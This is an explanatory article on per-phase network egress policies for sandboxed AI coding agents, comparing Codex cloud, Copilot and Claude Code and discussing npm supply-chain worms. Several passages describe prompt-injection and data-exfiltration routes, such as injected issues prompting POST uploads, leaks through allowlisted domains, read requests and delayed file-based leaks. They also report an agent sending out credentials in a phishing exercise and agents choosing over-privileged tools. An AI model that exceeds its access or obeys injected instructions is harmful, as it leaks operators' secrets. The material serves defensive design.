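# Per-phase network permissions for sandboxed code execution by AI agents

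## Least privilege, outbound access and the phases of an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads a file, runs a command, checks the result and picks the next command. Coding agents do much of this inside a sandbox, an isolated environment (a process, a container or a small virtual machine) that keeps their commands away from the rest of the host. The sandbox usually has some outside connection for fetching packages and data. Egress, or outbound access, is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and an egress policy sets which destinations the sandbox may contact. Many such policies are allowlists, which block every destination not listed. Exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of data out of the sandbox.

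An agent's need for outbound network access (egress) changes during a run. A typical run has an install phase, in which the agent downloads software from a package registry (a public service such as PyPI or npm), a fetch phase for data, an execute phase in which code runs, and a deliver phase in which the result goes to whoever requested it. A single egress policy for the whole run has to permit whatever any phase needs, so code in the execute phase can use the access that the install phase needed. The alternative is to give each phase its own policy. The central step in this approach is lockdown, when the operator removes or narrows outbound access before untrusted code runs. Untrusted code here means code that no responsible person has reviewed, whether a model or a third party wrote it.

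### Least privilege and confinement

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, supports using an allowlist rather than a list of forbidden destinations. A mistake in an allowlist blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden destinations lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

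Least privilege limits what a program may access, but it does not settle how to stop a program that needs to read a secret from passing it on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named this difficulty. It describes a customer who runs a borrowed program, the "service", on his own data and wants to be sure that it cannot send the data to the service's owner. The customer can see from wrong outputs that the service has done its job badly, but he generally has no sign of a leak.

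Several of the possible leaks on Lampson's list need no open connection at the moment of the theft. A service with memory can collect data and hand it over the next time its owner calls it. It can write to a permanent file that the owner reads later. It can also encode information in the bill, which the owner must see, or in the load it puts on the machine. Lampson therefore began by requiring that a confined program be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next. It would then be enough to bar the program from calling any other program, but he thought this rule of total isolation "quite impractical". He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For agents, this rule covers every helper service that a sandbox can still reach after lockdown, such as an internal package cache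 that fetches packages from a registry on behalf of sandboxes.

Per-phase permissions add a time limit to least privilege, so that a program gives up a right when the step that needed it ends. Whether the 1975 wording requires this depends on what counts as the job. The test suite may keep the installer's network access if the job is the whole agent run, but not if each step is a separate job. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adopts the stricter reading, under which any extra right an action needs should be revoked as soon as the action ends. In the paper's own design, a temporary agent handles each task with only the data it needs, and the system then discards the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the approach "adaptive least privilege" in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) and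 lists it among open research questions. One reservation in the brief is that constantly granting and revoking rights would be a nuisance for recurring jobs, such as a daily calendar update.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw that revoking a right is harder than never granting it. If an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage the work. They also required that when authority changes, the system update any remembered result of an earlier check. A network connection that a program opened before lockdown and still holds afterwards is such a remembered result.

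### Where the danger comes from

Three things can turn an agent's sandbox against the person who set it up. One is prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that a model treats as an instruction. Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains the cause in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Language models receive the operator's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and they cannot reliably tell which instructions carry authority.

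A malicious package can do harm without deceiving the model, because its code runs with whatever rights the sandbox has. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a process sandbox for developers' machines, Wang and Zheng (2026) therefore assume that an attacker may influence package scripts and downloaded files as well as tool outputs and model-generated commands. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a compromised tool can both execute malicious code and return text that steers the model.

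Even without an attacker, a model may exceed its task by using access that nobody meant it to use for that purpose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Asking a human each time may be a weak remedy, since the same paper cites a vendor's figure that users of a coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Automatic screening has gaps too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that a two-stage classifier at Anthropic missed 17% of a set of 52 "overeager" actions, or about nine of them. The set was small and hand-picked, so this percentage is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. When CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with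 five partner agencies, it also listed privilege escalation and emergent behaviours among the risks.

Willison gives three conditions for stealing data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bases a design rule on a similar list. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent have at most two of the three properties in a session, and that an agent needing all three work under human supervision or an equally reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes of state, such as altering a record.

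A coding agent can hardly avoid private data, since the repository is private, or untrusted content, since packages and web pages come from strangers. But it can do without the network for part of the time. Willison's survey of reported flaws gives some informal support for restricting network access, since vendors fixed nearly all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data got out.

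### A failing test, two secrets and four phases

For example, an agent might be asked to repair a failing test in a Python repository. One file in the repository holds a database password, and an environment variable holds a token for the package registry. Both are bearer credentials, so anyone who holds them can use them. The model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's provider. The test needs a sample dataset from a public data host, and the agent delivers its repair by pushing a branch to a code host. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential for the push, so the only secrets inside are the database password and the registry token.

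The fixed policy in this example is an allowlist of those three hosts for the whole run, which is already much stricter than open internet access.

| Phase | What runs | What is readable | Reachable under one fixed policy | Reachable under per-phase policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install | The package installer and any scripts that packages bring with them | Repository, password file, registry token | Registry, data host, code host | Registry |
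| Fetch | A download command that the agent wrote | The same, plus installed packages and the dataset | Registry, data host, code host | Data host |
| Execute | The test suite, the installed packages and the agent's patch | The same, plus test output | Registry, data host, code host | Nothing |
| Deliver | Version-control commands that push the branch | The same, plus anything that earlier phases saved | Registry, data host, code host | Code host |

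The fixed policy allows twelve pairings of phase and destination, and the per-phase policies allow three. The readable column is the same in both cases so that only network access differs. A stricter design would also reduce what is readable, for instance by removing the registry token once installation ends.

The count slightly overstates the benefit of per-phase policies, because one open destination can be enough for an attacker. Wang and Zheng point out that an address with a legitimate purpose may also serve endpoints that an attacker controls, so they want rules on the HTTP method, host and path as well. For example, the code host that stores the project's repository also stores other people's, which may include an attacker's.

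### Direct and delayed leaks

None of these works writes the conditions for a leak out phase by phase, but it takes little to get there from Lampson and Willison. For any phase *p*, let U(*p*) mean that something the operator does not trust influences what runs, R(*p*) that whatever runs can read a secret, and N(*p*) that it can reach a destination from which an outsider could obtain the data. In a direct leak, the secret leaves in the phase in which the untrusted influence reads it. That requires

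U(*p*) and R(*p*) and N(*p*).

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an attack may fail for other reasons. U is broader than Willison's condition about untrusted content, because a malicious package satisfies it even if the model never reads anything the attacker wrote, and so does a model that exceeds its task. An operator who does not trust the model must assume U is true in every phase, which leaves only R and N to work on.

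Under the fixed policy, all three conditions hold in the execute phase. Lockdown makes N(execute) false, so a direct leak in that phase is impossible even if the other two conditions hold. The method's main attraction is that this conclusion does not depend on the model recognising an injection, a scanner detecting a bad package, or anyone predicting which danger will arise. However, N(execute) must actually be false, and a package cache that still answers requests may count as a reachable destination, as may a DNS resolver, the service that turns a hostname into a network address.

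Lockdown does not change the install phase. If packages run their own scripts during installation, that unreviewed code can read secrets and reach the registry, even under the per-phase policies in the table. Narrowing the allowed destinations helps somewhat, but running the scripts while the network is closed would help more.

A delayed leak takes longer and needs less. Code saves data in a phase without network access, and the data leaves in a later phase that has it. For a phase *p* and a later phase *q*, write S(*p*, *q*) for the condition that state saved in *p* is still available in *q*. A delayed leak then requires

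U(*p*) and R(*p*) and S(*p*, *q*) and N(*q*).

N(*p*) does not appear in the formula, so closing the network in *p* has no effect on it. Once untrusted code has read a secret, the secret can leak if the saved state reaches a later phase with network access. In the example, a package that runs during the tests might copy the password into a file in the repository. If the deliver phase then pushes the branch with that file, the password leaves the sandbox over a connection that the operator deliberately opened, even if nothing in the deliver phase is malicious. This is Lampson's permanent file, and Claude Code is a present-day case in which files remain after the network is closed.

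Besides files, background processes and the model's conversation may carry state from one phase to the next. If a test prints the password, the password enters the conversation, and an injected instruction could make the agent repeat it in the description of its repair. Changing the sandbox's network rules does not block that path, because the model runs outside the sandbox.

Between phases, an operator can address S by discarding both the sandbox and the conversation and carrying over only what someone has checked. Alternatively, the operator can keep N false for the rest of the run and let a separate system collect the result. The result is then a channel, much like the bill in Lampson's list. He thought a suitably restricted form of bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A source code patch can hold far more, so a person or a program still has to inspect it.

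Meta describes a version of the same reasoning as a one-way switch. An agent may begin with internet access and no private data, and later gain access to internal systems once communication is off. In the notation above, N holds without R at first, and then R holds without N permanently. The repair example departs from this pattern because both secrets are in the sandbox before the first package arrives, and because the network opens again for delivery.

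### Why the policy is hard to write in advance

All of this assumes that someone can say what each phase needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why that is harder for an agent than for, say, a phone app. An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and chooses permissions to suit, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. In an agent, the model writes programs as it goes, working from a user's request in ordinary language, so no developer has matched permissions to a fixed set of tasks and there is no fixed program for an analyst to read.

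In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the policy has to change while the conversation contains text from strangers that could influence the change. Clearing the conversation first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

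Wang and Zheng find the same problem with network rules. A fixed policy must be set before the agent decides what to run. The install step needs network access that the test step should not keep, and a single fixed set of rules for one invocation cannot allow access in the first step and remove it in the second. However, a supervising program can detect when the test runner starts and tighten the rules then.

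In the repair example, nobody may know that the test needs the data host until the agent reads the test. If the operator left that host off the list, the agent cannot complete a legitimate repair. Listing every plausible host would avoid this but comes close to recreating the fixed policy. Letting a model decide does not obviously help, because according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, frontier models both withhold access that a task needs and grant access that it does not.

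*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for broad, role-based permissions because nobody could issue a new set to a human employee for every task. It argues that software can compute an agent's permissions when it assigns the work, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. The paper adds that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential it never received. That point seems right, even if software can't reliably compute the permissions. The claim that it can is less certain, because machine-readable text may not determine what the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the division of a task into permitted pieces can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader piece than the user intended.

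Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls, which in one evaluation reduced the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents remained useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for figures on false denials, user burden and delay as well as blocked attacks, and finds no agreed criteria in the field.

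Experiments can also show whether a permission was necessary. *Aletheia* (2026) tests the permissions requested by rule files, which are a repository's instructions for coding agents. It runs the agent with the permissions that a rule requests, then again with one removed, to see whether the task still succeeds. The same method could show that a given repair did not need network access to the data host. However, the result comes only after a run, and a different repair may need different access.

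Per-phase network rules require less foresight than a policy for each task, because the operator has to predict only what a kind of step needs, not what the agent will do during it. For example, an operator can guess before seeing the task that a test suite can run without outside hosts. OpenAI's Codex cloud, a hosted product, builds in a similar guess by running setup online and the agent offline. If the guess is wrong, a connection fails and someone notices, as should happen with a fail-safe default.

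Per-phase permissions are harder to apply when an agent does not go through its phases in order. Halfway through the tests, it may find that a package is missing and need the registry again, after untrusted code has already run. Reopening the network in the same sandbox meets the last two conditions for a delayed leak. Refusing access may end the repair, and starting again in a fresh sandbox takes time.

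A list of allowed destinations also cannot restrict what a program does with a credential at one of those destinations. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a key to upload a container image. Access control can only grant or deny the key, and here the agent must have it, but the operator wants the key used only for that upload. Information-flow control, which labels data and tracks the labels through a program, is designed to enforce this kind of rule. When data passes through a language model, however, one can currently assume only that every output carries the labels of every input, so before long everything has every label. The registry token in the repair example raises the same problem. The installer needs the token and the registry is the right destination, but an egress policy that names only the registry does not restrict what a package script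 does there with the token.

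## OpenAI Codex cloud: online setup, offline agent

Codex cloud is OpenAI's hosted coding agent. A user connects a GitHub repository and describes a task, and the agent works on it in a container on OpenAI's servers. The product's documentation page *Agent approvals & security* describes a "two-phase runtime model". Setup runs first and can use the network. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access in the environment, the saved configuration that holds a repository's setup script, variables and network settings. In the repair example, the install and fetch phases both happen during setup, and lockdown begins when the agent starts work.

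### From checkout to diff

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps of a task. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository at the chosen branch or commit. It then runs the setup script, a series of shell commands that the user writes in the environment's settings. Codex can install dependencies automatically for projects that use common package managers such as npm or pip. It applies the agent's internet setting only after setup. The agent then edits code and runs checks in a loop, and returns an answer and a diff, which lists the changed lines. The user can turn the diff into a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes) or ask a follow-up question.

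According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, so a package that runs its own code during installation can contact any host. The per-phase policies in the repair example are stricter, allowing only the registry during installation. Setup is safer in one respect than an agent phase with the same access, because the model is not yet in control and so can't be redirected by an instruction hidden in an issue or a web page. The untrusted influence during setup comes from the packages and from whoever can edit the repository's package list.

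### Variables, secrets and copies of secrets

Codex offers two ways to give a task a value such as a token. An environment variable lasts for the whole task, and any command in the container can read it. A secret has an extra layer of encryption, and Codex decrypts it only to run the task. Only setup scripts can use the secret, and Codex removes it before the agent phase starts, as *Agent approvals & security* confirms. In the notation for leaks, R is therefore false for that secret in the agent phase, even if the user later turns on internet access.

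Codex removes the secret value it supplied, but there is no sign that it also removes copies. Setup runs in its own shell session, so a variable exported by the script disappears when the session ends. OpenAI therefore tells users to add variables that should persist to the shell's startup file or to the environment settings. If a script writes a secret to the startup file, the secret remains readable for the rest of the task. A package manager's login command can also leave a secret readable, though less visibly, by saving the token in a configuration file. A careful setup script deletes such files before it ends.

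Some users want API keys to remain available while the agent works. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one such user considered having the setup script copy secrets back into the environment, but saw that this would be equivalent to listing the keys as ordinary variables and take more work. Another participant preferred to wrap each authenticated service in a tool, so that the model never sees the key. Credential injection, which adds the key to a request outside the sandbox, uses a similar idea.

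### The cached container

Running setup for every task would be slow, so Codex caches a prepared container for up to 12 hours. To prepare the container, Codex clones the repository, checks out the default branch, runs the setup script and saves the result. When a later task uses the cached container, Codex checks out the task's branch and runs an optional maintenance script, which can update dependencies if setup ran on an older commit. Changing either script, a variable or a secret invalidates the cache.

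The maintenance script runs before Codex applies the agent's internet setting, so it can use the network to update packages. It also runs on the task's branch, whereas setup ran on the default branch. If an outside contributor proposed that branch, its dependency list may include packages that nobody on the team has reviewed, and a maintenance script that follows the list would install them while the container is online.

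OpenAI says that the cache speeds up follow-ups as well as new tasks. Reusing a copy saved straight after setup is safe because it contains nothing that the agent's commands wrote. If a container resumed for a follow-up kept files from the agent phase, the maintenance script would run with network access after untrusted code had run, making a delayed leak possible. The documentation suggests the safe case, since it describes Codex as saving the state when setup ends, but it does not explain how a follow-up recovers the agent's earlier edits.

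In Business and Enterprise workspaces, all users who have access to an environment share its cache. If one setup run installs a malicious package or leaves a token in a file, either can remain in several colleagues' containers until the cache expires or someone resets it. A colleague who never saw the token could ask the agent to print it. The shared cache does not by itself give an offline agent network access. However, internet access is also set per environment, so if one person enables it, it applies to everyone whose tasks start from the same cached files. A team that needs internet access for only a few tasks would do better to create a second environment for those tasks.

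### The repair task in Codex cloud

For the failing test, the user registers the registry token as a secret and writes a setup script that installs the packages and downloads the sample dataset. The checkout includes the file with the database password. During setup, scripts can read both secrets and reach the whole internet, so a malicious installation script could steal either one.

When the agent starts, Codex removes the token and turns off network access. The test suite, the installed packages and the agent's patch can no longer read the token, unless setup left a copy. They can still read the password file, because it is part of the repository and nobody registered its contents as a secret. With N false, they cannot send the password to an outside host.

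As before, the password can still leave in the agent's answer or in the diff. The user's review is the last check before the diff becomes a pull request, and an encoded password in a long test file is much harder to spot than a plain one in a changed line. It is better to keep the password out of the repository, for instance by giving the tests a throwaway database whose password protects nothing valuable.

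If no one knows that the test needs the dataset until the agent discovers it, the user must either add the download to the setup script and start again or allow access to the data host during the agent phase.

### Opening the agent phase

A user who turns agent access on chooses an allowlist of domains and, optionally, a limit on HTTP methods. The allowlist can start empty or from a preset named "Common dependencies", and the user can add domains to either. It can also permit every domain. All outbound internet traffic passes through an HTTP/HTTPS proxy, which could enforce both limits, although it would have to decrypt encrypted requests to read their methods. The narrowest setting for the repair task is an empty list plus the data host, with read methods only.

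The preset is much broader. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, counted 71 domains and warned that any of them might provide a way to exfiltrate data. The current list also has 71 entries, including google.com, azure.com and github.com as well as package registries. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* states that researchers have demonstrated exfiltration through the preset. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in the warning, but the code host in the repair example has the same weakness.

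The method limit permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request a page, its headers, or the options a server supports. It blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs normally use to send or change data. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a GitHub issue that asks the agent to run a supposedly faulty script, which sends the latest commit to an outside server in a POST request. Either limit would have stopped it, the allowlist by refusing the server and the method limit by refusing the POST. The method limit matters more when the user has to allow a host, such as a registry, that handles both downloads and uploads on the same domain. One drawback is that Git uses POST even to fetch code over HTTPS.

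A read request can carry data too. The program making the request sets the contents of its headers and its address, including the part after the question mark, and the server receives all of this even if the requested page does not exist. An attacker can obtain the data only by seeing the server's incoming requests. At an official registry, normally only the registry's staff can see them, but a platform that hosts its customers' own services passes the requests on to the customer. Protection therefore depends mostly on which domains are allowed, while the method limit removes the easiest way to send out large amounts of data. Anthropic's guide to sandboxing warns that any approach that allows outbound access can still leak what the agent can read.

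### The route to the model

The repair example assumed that the model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. In Codex cloud, the model does run outside, on OpenAI's servers rather than in the user's container. The control program sends the conversation to the model, receives the next command and has it executed. A designer can put this program either inside or outside the sandbox.

*Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that, for a web task, a worker process creates the container, launches a program called the App Server in it to host the agent loop, and keeps a channel to that program open. The loop needs the model to choose each command, so it must keep some route to the model provider even when the user has set internet access to "Off". Chen describes the channel to the worker but not the route by which the loop reaches the model. The security of the offline phase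 depends partly on whether the agent's commands could also use that route.

OpenAI is more explicit with developers who run agents in their own sandboxes through its Agents API. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells them to restrict outbound traffic to approved endpoints. These must include the hosts required by the executor, the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service. It also warns that code written by the agent can read the executor's key. OpenAI limits the potential damage by allowing this key only to connect environments, and tells developers to keep the more powerful application key outside the sandbox.

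A model provider is hard to allowlist safely because its service is designed to accept text and files. If the network rule checks only the hostname, untrusted code could send data to the provider with someone else's API key, and the data would end up in that person's account. A proxy can prevent this by accepting only requests that use the credential issued to the session.

Moving the control program out of the sandbox avoids part of the problem. Anthropic did this with Claude Cowork, an agent for users who are less able to judge shell commands. The control program first ran in the same virtual machine as the code, but Anthropic later moved it to the host computer for reliability and kept code execution in the virtual machine (InfoQ, 2026). The control program therefore no longer needs a network route from the virtual machine to the model.

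Under both arrangements, the provider receives whatever the agent reads. Anthropic notes that prompts and files go to the model with or without a sandbox. In the repair task, OpenAI receives the database password if the agent opens the file that contains it. This is not exfiltration in the sense used here, because the user authorised the service, but many organisations would still rather not send the password.

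### What the offline phase costs

Codex launched in May 2025 with no way to turn on network access during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a report on the safety of the model behind the product, listed four risks and cited the lack of network access as a safeguard against three of them: harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection. An offline agent cannot join a denial-of-service attack or accidentally erase a remote database. It also cannot read injected instructions on a live web page, so they can come only from the repository, its dependencies or the user's own configuration. The default therefore makes N false and also narrows U.

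OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore injections, which it did in 98% of cases in OpenAI's own tests. The tests included fairly plain attacks, such as telling the model to abandon its task, and a determined attacker can try more than once. Such training may also not help when the harmful instruction appears to come from the user. InfoQ describes an exercise in which a phishing message led an employee to ask Claude Code to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, by Anthropic's count, and a closed network would have stopped the transfer.

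For many early users, however, the closed network mainly meant that installation failed. *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, another forum thread, describes an agent that could not download a package manager and so could not run the tests for its own change. Others had the same trouble with npm and bun, and one wrote that none of their JavaScript or TypeScript repositories worked. The usual answer was to move the installation into the setup script, which several people had not known about, but one user still had errors from a package during setup. Another got past the problem by telling the installer to skip the packages' own scripts. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, an early review, complained that some things were harder to diagnose and test without web access.

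OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced optional internet access during tasks in a note dated 3 June 2025, 18 days after launch. Access stayed off by default. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the intended uses as installing dependencies, upgrading packages and running tests that need external resources. That September, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explained that the strict launch setting had reduced risk while the company gathered feedback, and that users had replied that they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. It gives the example of an agent that finds it needs a dependency the user forgot to configure.

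Some users soon depended on the option. When the control temporarily disappeared from the settings page that June, a participant in *Codex missing internet access controls* called it the only reason they used Codex instead of other products. All these accounts come from people reporting problems, so they show what went wrong but not how often.

Tests against a live service are the hardest case because the service must respond during the test, so a setup script can't help. In *Codex internet access not working*, a user's end-to-end tests could not reach an outside API even with access enabled. One suggested cause was that the test program tried to connect directly and had to be configured to use the proxy, but a second user tried that and reported the same failure. Such tests often also need an API key, which must be stored as an ordinary environment variable because Codex has removed its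 secrets by then. Untrusted code then runs with a readable credential and an open network, which undoes both of Codex's protections. Using a simulated service, or a test account with a low-value key, avoids most of that exposure.

OpenAI does not apply the offline default to all its products. The sandboxes it hosts for its Agents API allow outbound access unless the developer disables or restricts it.

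### Defaults in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code

Two competing hosted agents, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, have some network access while they work. GitHub documents a firewall for Copilot, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes the network settings for Claude Code. Both agents can also use servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside tools.

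| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default access while the agent works | None | Package and container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads and the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs | A "Trusted" list of registries, code hosts, cloud platforms and other development services |
| Access during setup | Full internet | Outside the firewall | The same level as for the agent |
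| Processes that the agent-phase limits cover | Commands in the agent phase | Only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool | Setup scripts, startup hooks and the agent's commands |
| Connections outside those limits | The control program's route to the model | MCP servers and setup steps | GitHub operations, MCP connectors and the Anthropic API |

Like Codex, Copilot has an open setup phase followed by a narrower agent phase, but the registries stay reachable after lockdown. Whether its firewall covers a process also depends on how the process started, so the rules for the agent's shell commands don't apply to an MCP server in the same environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. The firewall does improve on a plain list of domains, because a custom rule can name a path on a host, and Copilot reports the address and command of a blocked request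 in the pull request, so the user learns what access the task lacked. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that an organisation can impose its settings on all repositories from April 2026, though by default each repository still decides.

Claude Code on the web has one network level for the whole session, so it is a fixed policy as defined earlier. A user can choose "None", but then package installation in the setup script fails too. Preparing the container online and then closing the network does not seem to work either, because Anthropic reruns the setup script when the allowed hosts change. The default list of allowed hosts includes large cloud platforms where anyone can rent storage.

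Anthropic handles GitHub credentials more strictly. The user's real GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine, and a separate proxy adds it to GitHub requests. There is no secrets store for other credentials, and Anthropic advises against putting keys in environment variables, which every command in the session can read. In the repair task, the credential for pushing the branch would be safe, but if the user supplied the registry token as an environment variable, commands could read it during the tests while the public registries were still reachable.

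## Package installation: separating download from execution

Codex cloud and Copilot both treat setup as the safer phase and leave its network open. That trust is misplaced if installing a package runs third-party code that can read a registry token.

### Code that runs during installation

npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, lets a package declare install scripts, which are commands that run before, during or after its installation. They have ordinary uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Until July 2026, npm ran them automatically. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes the result: the scripts ran with the user's full privileges before the user's own program had called the package at all. The paper cites estimates that only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but that an average package implicitly trusts 79 others. At that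 rate, 79 packages would include one or two with install scripts, quite possibly from authors the user has never heard of.

Other languages have similar mechanisms. Rust's package manager runs a package's build script when it compiles the package. Python packages come as wheels or source distributions. The installer, pip, only unpacks wheels, which are already built, but it builds source distributions by running the package's own code. In the repair example, installation may therefore run unreviewed code even though the repository is in Python.

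### The Shai-Hulud worm

On 14 September 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, learned of a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the worm spread through maintainers' compromised accounts and added malicious install scripts to popular packages. The scripts searched each victim's machine for credentials and sent them out. If they found an npm token, they used it to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) lists GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services among the targets.

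GitHub reported removing more than 500 compromised packages, and CISA gives the same figure, citing two security companies. That figure may count versions rather than packages, since a press report summarised in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* put the total at 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions.

The second wave, in November, was larger. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages and 1,092 infected versions. The worm published stolen data in public GitHub repositories, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) collected over 30,000 of these repositories. The number of victims is uncertain because many held duplicate data and the worm sometimes used one victim's account to publish another's secrets.

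Wiz traced 99% of infections to the script that runs before installation and estimated that only 23% occurred on developers' own machines. Many of the others were in automated build systems' containers, which, like an agent's sandbox, install packages with nobody watching. A container limits access to the host but does not protect credentials placed inside it.

In the repair example, an install policy that allowed connections only to the registry would have blocked the upload to GitHub. It would not have stopped the worm from spreading, because the worm published its infected packages through the registry. A published package can also contain stolen data. The registry token should therefore permit downloads only.

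### What npm and other package managers changed

After the worm, GitHub first proposed limiting publishing tokens to seven days and encouraging trusted publishing, in which an approved build service proves its identity to the registry without a stored token. PyPI, the Python registry, introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. Since May 2026, npm maintainers have also been able to choose staged publishing, which GitHub describes as holding a new version back until a person approves it with two-factor authentication. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub expects tokens that bypass two-factor authentication to keep direct publishing rights until around January 2027.

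The same announcement introduced npm version 12, which no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. By default, it also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or web addresses outside the registry. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) had warned that a Git dependency could run code during installation even with scripts switched off. pnpm, an alternative to npm, had blocked install scripts since January 2025, according to Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code*.

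An approved script still runs during installation, with whatever network access that phase has. According to npm's documentation, approvals are stored in the project's package.json file, so an agent that can edit the repository can approve a script itself unless the operator protects that file or supplies a reviewed copy.

Malware can run without an install script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a campaign across at least 19 npm packages in which the hidden code ran when a program imported the package. In the repair example, that would happen during the tests. With install scripts blocked, the malicious code would still run in the execute phase, where lockdown would block its network access. On developers' machines, part of this malware waited 48 to 96 hours before acting, so an uneventful test run would have been weak evidence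 that the package was safe.

Package managers have also begun to delay installing new releases, which helps only if somebody detects the malware during the delay. Robert writes that pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026, while npm's delay is optional and off by default. GitHub's Dependabot now waits at least three days before proposing dependency updates, except for security fixes. Datadog Security Labs observed that the November packages remained compromised for several hours, so even a one-day delay would probably have avoided most of them.

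Malicious packages are hard to detect at npm's scale. More than 30,000 packages appear each day, hundreds of them with malicious code, and GitHub has a person confirm each detection because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. A month earlier, another worm, ChainDrop, had infected more than 400 packages according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), or more than 1,300 according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. ChainDrop is weak evidence about npm 12's new defaults because it appeared only weeks after that release, when many users had presumably not upgraded. But it does show that operators can't rely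 on the registry to remove every malicious package before an agent installs it.

### How the hash check works

Build systems have long separated downloading from building, mainly for reproducibility. A build that fetches whatever a server currently provides may produce a different result later. To prevent this, build systems download known files with the network on and no package code running, then build with the network off.

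The check that connects the two steps uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. A lockfile records the exact version of every package that a project uses, usually with a hash for each file. For a file *f*, the check works as follows:

1. Before the run, someone selects the package version and records *h* = SHA-256(*f*) in the lockfile.
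2. The download program requests the file, with only the registry reachable. It does not run anything in the file.
3. The program receives a file *g* and computes SHA-256(*g*).
4. If the result differs from *h*, the program reports an error and the installation stops.
5. If the two values match, the program saves the file. When all the files have passed, the operator closes the network and starts the build.

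A match shows that *g* is the expected file, since no one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the registry since the first step, provided the hash comes from a source the attacker does not control. If the registry supplies a new hash with each download, an attacker who controls the registry can replace both the file and its hash.

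A matching hash does not show that the file is harmless. If a developer created the lockfile while an infected release was the newest version, the lockfile records the infected file's hash, and the check will accept that file every time. An older lockfile would have kept out the infected releases until someone updated it, because the worm published them as new versions. CISA therefore advised projects to pin their dependencies to safe releases from before 16 September 2025.

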